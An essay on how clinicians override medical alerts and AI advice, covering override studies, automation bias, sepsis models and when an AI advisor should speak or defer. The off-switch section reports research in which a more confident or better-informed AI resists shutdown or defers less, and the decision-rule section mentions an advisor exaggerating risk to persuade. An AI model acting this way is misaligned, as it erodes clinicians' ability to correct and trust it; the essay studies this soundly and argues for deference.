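Suppose the hospital's log shows that the sepsis alert appeared at 14:02 and the physician closed it after four seconds and ordered 700 millilitres. If the patient dies, her family's lawyer can demand the log before trial, and courts usually admit records that an organisation keeps routinely. The log would help to prove that the physician had a warning, and the four seconds would suggest that the physician barely considered it, but neither would show that more fluid would have saved the patient.

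Without the software, the family would need an expert to argue that the physician should have recognised the danger. The software adds a time-stamped warning that their lawyer can show the jury. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the scans, so in radiology the warning may be on the image itself. Even the federal Right to Override Act would not keep the sepsis log out of a malpractice case.

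A physician who expects this may follow advice she doubts. If she orders the full volume and it harms the patient, the log will record that she followed the hospital's own software. But accepting the advice after only four seconds is also evidence of carelessness, especially if the same screen listed the patient's heart failure.

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about an imagined system that recommends drug doses. One feared that a lawyer would challenge a recorded rejection of the system's advice by asking which guidelines it was based on. Yet most said they would disregard the AI when it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The mock-juror studies suggest that these physicians may have misjudged the risk. Ten interviews cannot establish how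 physicians in general behave, but they suggest that fear of a lawsuit can lead clinicians either to follow AI advice or to reject it.

If a physician records her reason for overriding an alert, the log can help her defend herself in court, just as it can help a nurse in a grievance. She might write, "Acute heart failure, fluid on lungs. 250 mL now, recheck pressure in 15 minutes." This shows that she considered the alert, had a medical reason to depart from it and planned to watch for trouble. One physician in Mansi and Riedl's study already uses documentation this way and feels more comfortable prescribing a drug after recording a specialist's view. The experiment with two scan readings offers some indirect support. Participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had formed a view before seeing the AI's, although the experiment did not test written reasons.

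If the hospital's other records show that only one in ten of these alerts led to a diagnosis of sepsis, the physician's expert can also cite that rate to explain why a careful clinician might doubt an alert.

A bad reason can hurt the physician, however. If she writes that the woman has acute heart failure without having examined her, the note becomes evidence of a second mistake. Choosing "clinical judgement" from a menu adds almost nothing to the fact that she closed the alert. When a patient is in shock, the physician may have to treat first and write later, but a reason she adds after the patient has died will look like an excuse, and the time stamp will show when she wrote it.

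## How often are clinicians right to reject the advice?

Clinicians reject most of the drug-safety alerts they see, and reviewers who later read the patients' charts usually judge most of these overrides appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compared 23 studies. Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. By contrast, the evidence on newer AI advisors comes mostly from written test cases, on which the software is often more accurate than the clinicians who reject its advice.

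### What an override rate mixes together

Suppose a hospital's sepsis software flags 100 patients in a week, ten of whom have sepsis, and clinicians override 90 of the alerts. If they acted on the alerts for the ten patients with sepsis, they made no mistakes. If they were too tired to read the alerts and acted on ten at random, the override rate would still be 90%, but on average they would have overridden the alerts for nine of the ten patients with sepsis.

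Clinicians are right to ignore some alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that an academic medical centre's new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

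Other overrides reflect something the clinician knows about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because they knew the patient had tolerated it. The rate also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, so a hospital could change its override rate by showing the same warning to clinicians in different specialties.

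Fatigue is the third factor. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The data came partly from the nurses' own reports, and other differences between busy and quiet shifts could also explain the result.

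Logs rarely separate these causes. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analysed 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where physicians in training overrode 64% of their alerts and senior faculty 56%. The trainees may have overridden more because they were more tired or less experienced. But physicians overrode a smaller share of alerts for the most severely ill patients (57%) than for the least ill (69%), which suggests that they were not dismissing every alert by reflex.

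### How researchers judge an override

In a chart review, physicians, pharmacists or nurses first write criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert, using guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then read the patient records for a sample of overrides and decide whether each override met the criteria. For example, they might accept an override of a high-dose alert if the patient had already tolerated that dose. They settle disagreements by discussion.

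Reviewers can only judge what somebody wrote down. If Adam Hart had silently dismissed the sepsis alert in Nevada because he saw a dialysis catheter, and nobody had charted the catheter, a reviewer might have called his override careless. Reviewers can also wrongly approve an override if the clinician recorded a good reason but didn't act on it. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The physicians' most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", which is only a good reason if somebody then monitors the patient.

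Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected mostly agreed. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. But reviewers who apply the same bad criterion will also agree. Reviewers may also have expectations about the clinicians. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the reviewers knew they might be reading the charts of frequent overriders, though they didn't know any individual's override rate.

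The other method is to look at what happened to the patient. This is closer to what matters, but a careless override often does no harm, and a patient can get worse after a sensible one. Only five of the 23 studies examined injuries from drugs, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In one of these, from six intensive care units, inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be followed by a possible or definite injury. However, 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug. The two measures also overlapped, because reviewers considered the patient's QT interval, a measurement of heart rhythm, when they judged some overrides, and they counted a very long QT interval afterwards as an injury. A patient who started with a long interval could add to both the inappropriate overrides and the injuries.

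Serious harm from overriding alerts seems to be rare. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The review found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and identified seven injuries from drugs. Injuries were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

### Overridden drug alerts

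How often clinicians are right depends heavily on the type of alert. The table gives the ranges that Poly and colleagues found.

| Alert warns about | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| The dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| A drug that is risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
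| A drug or dose that is risky with poor kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Allergy warnings are therefore a good place to remove useless alerts, while overrides of warnings about older patients are worth reviewing. For drug interaction warnings, the share of overrides that were right varies so widely that a hospital would have to review its own cases.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and reviewed eight overrides by each. They judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

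Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged each alert separately from the physician's response. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. 
Physicians' responses were appropriate 92.4% of the time, mostly because so few alerts were relevant, but physicians wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

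The exact figures need caution because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that physicians often overrode, 28 is a small number, and the reviewers' agreement about the physicians' responses was only fair (a kappa of 0.28). The pattern is plausible, though, and it is a problem for any hospital that uses override rates in performance reviews, because penalising a high rate would mostly penalise correct decisions.

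The study also shows that logs can undercount overrides. Some physicians deleted an order when the alert appeared and then placed the same order again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override and got a rate of 92.9%, whereas their earlier study of log data alone had found 61.9%. Part of the difference is because the two studies covered different alerts.

### Overridden sepsis alerts

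Many clinicians had good reason to doubt the first version of Epic's widely used sepsis model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested it in two county emergency departments, where 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Among patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

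When about 12 alerts in 13 are false, a clinician who dismisses every one will usually be right, but will miss every patient the software could have helped. Hospitals often respond by muting an alert for a while after it appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined how muting affects the second version of the model. With muting, the model's score fell to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means always ranking patients with sepsis above those without it. This is probably because an early false alarm mutes the later alert that would have come at the right time.

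TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, has a better record. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38%. Many of the patients whose alerts were evaluated but not confirmed did not have sepsis, so those evaluations were not necessarily mistakes. A more useful group is the 2,463 patients who had sepsis, needed at least four days of antibiotics and had their alert evaluated within three hours. Clinicians dismissed the alert for 712 of them, or 29%.

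Clinicians were more likely to dismiss the advice when the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is an understandable mistake. But they were also more likely to dismiss it in the evening or at night, even after the researchers accounted for how patients presented. The time of day should not change whether a patient has sepsis, so this suggests that workload or fatigue played a part.

Mayo Clinic Platform also reports that patients with sepsis had 19% lower mortality when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. This probably overstates the harm of dismissing an alert, because clinicians dismissed more alerts for patients with severe and complicated illness, who were already more likely to die.

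Clinicians sometimes dismiss an alert without disagreeing with it. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts when someone was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, or when they weren't on the team caring for the patient. Logging these dismissals as overrides makes clinicians look more sceptical than they are.

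### When researchers make the advice wrong

Researchers can review charts to find out whether clinicians reject too much advice, and can give clinicians deliberately wrong advice to find out whether they accept too much.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

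| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was misleading. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice improving accuracy.

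Physicians who know that AI makes mistakes can still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One randomly chosen group received suggestions with serious errors inserted. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the tool, and that those exposed to the errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

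Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In the experiment that Assembly member Bonta cited in support of AB 1979, showing clinicians a visual explanation of a biased model's output did not remove the harm (*AI Consilium*, 2026).

Experiments that use software's own mistakes give less alarming results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times, wrongly in 38 cases and rightly in 29. The 38 errors are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was not wrong in all 560, so the pathologists followed its wrong suggestions at a higher rate than that.

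In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They did so much more often when they thought no citation supported CORA's answer (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought one did (8 of 23).

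The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort.

### When overriding is very hard

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger obstacle in a randomised trial published in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take warfarin. Clinicians in the control group saw an ordinary warning that they could easily dismiss. Those in the other group had to call the pharmacy to continue with the prescription, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. The researchers called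 this a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could still get past it.

The 1,981 clinicians triggered 342 alerts. The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the near-hard stop, and after 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, the near-hard stop group would have had about 85 fewer successes.

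The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group did not get a drug when they needed it. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine said that none of the four was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that although the alert worked very well, "putting it in place actually hurt people".

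The trial does not settle whether the near-hard stop did more harm than good. It does not show that bleeds were prevented when nobody reordered the prescription within ten minutes, and the Seoul study suggests that some clinicians reorder later. Most patients were better off without the combination, but four suffered delays even though their physicians had good reason to prescribe it. An override right is supposed to help patients like these four. A near-hard stop is therefore better suited to blocking an order that is almost never right, such as a tenfold overdose, than to enforcing a fluid recommendation that is wrong for many patients with heart failure.

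### Clinician, AI and both together

Even if clinicians reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, they might still do better with the AI than without it. Three recent experiments let us compare clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 gave a diagnosis either before or after the physician did, and could then compare the two. Graders scored the reasoning and final diagnosis in each answer without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written it.

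In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a decision close to the one in the sepsis case. They asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for written cases of complicated sepsis. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The advice came from a model trained on hospital records, not from a language model.

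The third row of the table uses the dermatology study. Its figure for the AI alone is calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Best treatment in complex sepsis (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

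In the diagnosis trial, the AI's advantage over physicians who used it was not statistically significant. The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, not 87%.

The sepsis result is the only one in which physician and AI together did better than either alone, though the advantage over unaided physicians could be due to chance. The 56.3% comes from physicians who saw a single recommended treatment. Many adjusted the recommendation rather than accepting or ignoring it. When the advice was poor, they tended to choose something one step away, such as a little less fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be best than plans further from the advice. A hospital log would record such a choice as an override, even though the advice may have prompted the physician to reconsider.

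Older trials also found that clinicians gain less from AI than its scores when working alone would suggest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a second trial by Goh's team, with 92 physicians, GPT-4 improved decisions about patients' care, but *AI Consilium* notes that the physicians took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 by itself.

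*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result in radiology. In a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of 227 radiologists. Giving the radiologists the AI's output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies. The meta-analysis found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

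### Should clinicians overrule a more accurate model?

The dermatology study is a strong argument against overriding. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, or 78%. After seeing its answer, the physicians gave the right final answer in only 141. Had they always switched to CORA's answer, they would have scored 87.5% overall instead of 82.6%.

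The gap has probably grown since. In this part of the study, CORA ran on an open-weight model, Llama-4 Scout. GPT-5, a stronger model that newer ones have overtaken, correctly answered 92.7% of a larger set of similar questions without looking anything up. Most of the diagnosis trials used GPT-4, which is older than either. On tasks like these, a clinician who overrules a current model without new information is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

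A written case already contains much of the clinician's work, because someone has examined the patient, noticed what was unusual and decided what to write down. A vignette about Hart's patient would mention the dialysis catheter, and a good language model would then probably advise against the fluid. In the hospital, the software had only the record, and Hart had to look under the woman's collarbone to find the catheter.

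Software can also depend on clinicians' judgement without anyone noticing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic sepsis model's accuracy figure fell from 87% to 63% when the test used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs in the data that a clinician was already worried.

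A model's average accuracy can hide weaker performance in the cases where disagreement matters most. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that following it would have led to better results overall than what the clinicians actually did, but this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. A patient with both sepsis and heart failure could easily be in that group.

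Treatment also involves questions that a diagnostic test leaves out. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research from outpatient clinics in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. In its own small study, nine primary care physicians followed evidence-based recommendations more closely after reading an AI's suggestions, and they adopted those suggestions selectively. One rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

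This reply has little force in radiology, where most of what matters is in the image, which the clinician and the AI both have. It also doesn't help a clinician who has no bedside fact to point to. A physician who has noticed something can usually tell a language model about it and ask again, as the clinician in the sepsis case could do with the heart failure. If the model's advice still differs from her view once it has the same facts, she has less reason to trust that view, at least for a diagnosis. For a complex treatment decision, the sepsis trial still gives her reason to adjust the advice instead of accepting it as is.

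Few studies measure what happens to patients after clinicians accept or reject the advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published from January 2015 to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance, not patients' outcomes. In a more informative study, whenever a clinician rejected the software's advice during real care, a second clinician would examine the patient and compare the two plans without knowing which came from the software. This would show how many overrides were sound, and whether the facts that justified them were in the record or could be found only at the bedside.

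## When should an advisor speak up, and when should it yield?

Where the law or hospital policy gives a clinician the final say, the AI advisor chooses only whether to speak up and what to say. If the clinician in the sepsis case orders 700 millilitres of fluid instead of the recommended 2.1 litres, the advisor can object or stay silent, but the order goes through either way.

### A rule for speaking

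A comment helps if the clinician's plan is wrong and the comment corrects it. It does harm if the plan is right and the comment talks her out of it. Either way, it takes up some of her attention. A simple rule illustrates the trade-off. The advisor speaks if

p·q·H > (1 − p)·r·G + c

- p is the chance that the clinician's plan is wrong.
- q is the chance that speaking corrects a wrong plan.
- H is the harm avoided by correcting it.
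- r is the chance that speaking spoils a right plan.
- G is the harm of spoiling it.
- c is the cost in attention, on the same scale as H and G.

If q = 0.5, H = 10, r = 0.1, G = 5 and c = 0.2, the condition becomes 5p > 0.5(1 − p) + 0.2, which holds when p is above about 0.13. The advisor should therefore often speak even when the clinician is probably right, because with these values a missed correction does much more harm than a needless comment.

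These values are invented, but one recent study gives a rough idea of q and r. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw an AI's recommendation. Their initial diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 assessments. The study's counts imply that in these cases the clinicians corrected about 84% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 30% of their right ones. With those figures, the rule gives a threshold of 0.17. Clinicians may change their minds less readily in practice than in a study where no patient's treatment depends on the answer.

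In the sepsis case, p depends mostly on whether the woman's heart failure is stable or getting worse. If it is stable, the case for the full volume is stronger, so the advisor might put p at 0.4 and speak up. If it is getting worse, p might be 0.1, and the advisor should let the smaller order pass without comment. If the record doesn't show which, the advisor can ask.

The advisor can't use its own accuracy as p, because the clinician's decision is also evidence. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the advisor is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The advisor is right and the clinician wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse happens in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). So when they disagree, the advisor is right 69% of the time (18 ÷ 26), not 90%.

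Some errors aren't worth correcting. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that information is valuable for a decision only if it could change the action. The paper is about when an AI system should consult a human, but the point also applies to advice. Suppose a clinician puts the chance of sepsis at 70% and the advisor puts it at 85%. If antibiotics are the right choice at either figure, correcting her estimate doesn't help the patient.

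The attention cost c rises with the number of alerts. On a quiet shift, one more comment takes a few seconds. A nurse who has already had 20 alerts may skim the next one, which could be important. With the other numbers unchanged, raising c from 0.2 to 1 moves the threshold from 0.13 to 0.27, and raising it to 2 moves the threshold to 0.45. When c is 2, the advisor should stay silent even if there is a 40% chance that the woman is getting too little fluid. Removing useless alerts lowers c, which makes it worthwhile to show some warnings that the advisor would otherwise withhold.

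Some experimental evidence supports speaking selectively. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the user. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with advice that was always shown.

The same rule shows when the advisor should stop. A clinician who has rejected a warning is unlikely to change her mind if she hears it again. If q and r both fall to a tenth of their earlier values while c stays at 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.45. An advisor that puts p at 0.4 should therefore speak once and then yield. It can keep its stated view, since it only has to defer in action. If the woman's blood pressure then drops, both p and the chance that the clinician will listen rise, which gives the advisor a reason to speak again.

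The rule needs a separate requirement that the advisor report its real estimate, even when a false one would be more persuasive. Exaggeration can raise q, so an advisor that only maximised the expected benefit might report a 95% risk when its own estimate was 70%. The clinician would still sign the order, but her decision would be based on false information, so the advisor would not be respecting her final say.

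### The off-switch game

Some hospital software can place or hold orders as well as comment on them. AI safety researchers have used a formal model to examine what reason such a system would have to leave the decision to a human.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that aims only to benefit a human but is uncertain what the human wants. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. If the human always allows good plans and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the robot learns from the human's choice whether the plan was good.

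Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human judges correctly with probability h. The robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting gains 0.6 × h × 10 = 6h from good plans that the human allows.
- Waiting loses 0.4 × (1 − h) × 10 = 4 − 4h from bad plans that the human wrongly allows.

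Waiting is therefore worth 10h − 4, which is more than the 2 from acting alone when h is above 0.6. Waiting is worth 6 if the human is always right, but only 1 if the human decides by coin toss, in which case the robot does better acting alone.

In this example the plan has a 60% chance of being good, and the robot should defer only to a human who is right more than 60% of the time. The same rule holds for any plan that is more likely good than bad, as long as the gain and the loss are the same size. If the robot is 90% sure of its plan, it should defer only to a human who is right more than 90% of the time. On this model, a more accurate system has less reason to defer, and a physician who is right 80% of the time should no longer have the final say once the software is more than 80% sure of its plan.

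Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative. π is the probability that the human allows a plan, and π′ measures how steeply that probability rises with the plan's true value. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices follow the plan's value more closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a very small Δ is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task, and the toddler's choices give it almost no information about how well it is driving, so it shouldn't offer the child an off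 switch. A system trained on logs full of overrides by tired clinicians could come to treat clinicians in much the same way.

Making the system artificially unsure of itself would restore its reason to wait, but would make it less effective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, since overconfidence makes it hard to correct and underconfidence makes it ineffective. Some uncertainty still seems essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

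An advisor may also have read hundreds of pages of a patient's record that the physician hasn't had time to read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds such private information to the model and finds that the robot sometimes avoids being switched off even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate more never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the robot defer less. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the software's own calculation to protect a clinician's final say.

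### Reasons to yield to a less accurate clinician

One reason is that the software's confidence may be wrong. Suppose it reports 90% confidence but is right in only 70% of such cases, while the clinician is right in 80%. With the payoffs above, the software calculates that acting alone is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, but the true values are 4 and 5. Rechecking the calculation won't reveal the error, because the mistaken confidence is one of the inputs. This reason is strong when a patient differs from those in the software's training data, for example by having both sepsis and heart failure. It is weaker if the hospital tests the software's confidence on its own patients and finds it accurate.

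The clinician may also have facts that the advisor lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's dialysis catheter. If the clinician has time to share them, the advisor has a reason to ask before it yields. In an emergency, she may have no time to type, so the advisor has to allow for facts it doesn't have.

The patient's consent matters too. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient has had bad experiences and fears another bleed. A better prediction of the bleeding risk would not settle how much the patient minds it. But consent is a reason to yield to the patient,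 and to the physician only as far as she conveys what the patient wants. If nobody has asked the patient, the advisor should point that out.

Accountability is the most common argument for deferring to clinicians, and perhaps the weakest on its own. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a system that has no capacity for ethical judgement. A family can demand an explanation from a physician, and a licensing board can discipline her, but neither can do this to software. However, courts can hold a hospital or developer liable for a decision that software made. Having someone to blame also doesn't help a patient who has died. The argument is stronger if the accountable clinician catches mistakes, but a BMJ article (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct errors by complex AI systems.

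### The cost in lives

If the advisor is more accurate than the clinician but always yields, some patients will die because of that rule. The best-known recent version of this objection is a *JAMA* essay from August 2026 by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors makes care worse.

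*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When humans were better than the AI, combining the two improved results, but when the AI was better, adding a human made its results significantly worse. Most of the essay's medical evidence comes from simulated cases. One exception is a randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in its conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

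In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji argues that better scores on separate steps of care do not show that patients do better. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where a language-model advisor improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health, but it is not evidence against AI working alone, because the trial tested AI as support for clinicians. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, but their preference does not show which treatment is safer.

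An invented example shows how much harm an advisor can prevent by speaking up. In 1,000 disagreements, the advisor is right in 700, close to the 69% calculated above, and one in 50 patients on a wrong plan dies. As before, speaking up corrects half of the wrong plans and spoils a tenth of the right ones.

| What the advisor does | Patients on the wrong plan | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 700 | 14 |
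| Speaks once, then yields | 380 | 7.6 |
| Imposes its own plan every time | 300 | 6 |

An advisor that speaks up and then yields prevents 6.4 of the 8 deaths that it would prevent by imposing its plan. The other 1.6 deaths occur because the clinician has the final say. More patients die if clinicians rarely listen, with total deaths reaching 11.8 if speaking up corrects only a fifth of the wrong plans.

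That remaining harm is a serious argument for changing who decides on some tasks, perhaps including adjusting insulin doses. But legislators and hospitals can make that change in advance, task by task, after trials that measure outcomes. If an advisor made the change itself by obstructing orders it judged wrong, it would do so in every hospital that used it, including those where its confidence was misplaced.

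### Learning to defer

In a computer science method called learning to defer, developers train a model to decide some cases itself and hand the rest to a human, so that the two together make as few errors as possible. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Despite its name, it mostly solves a different problem from when an advisor should speak up or yield.

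Suppose half of a clinic's scans are clear and half are blurred. The model is right on 95% of the clear scans and 60% of the blurred ones, while the radiologist is right on 90% and 80%. Overall, the model is right on 77.5% of scans and the radiologist on 85%. If the model decides the clear scans and the radiologist decides the blurred ones, together they are right on 87.5%. To choose well which scans to hand over, the model has to consider the radiologist's accuracy as well as its own confidence. If it were right on 70% of a third kind of scan and the radiologist on 55%, it should keep those scans even though it is unsure.

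Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system to defer, using samples of an expert's past decisions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector determines whether to hand the case to the expert. In the simplest version, all errors count equally, whether the model or the expert makes them. Standard training methods can't minimise a count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth substitute based on cross-entropy, the usual measure for training classifiers. They prove that the substitute is consistent, which means that with enough data, minimising it also minimises the system's errors. Later researchers extended the method to choose among several experts.

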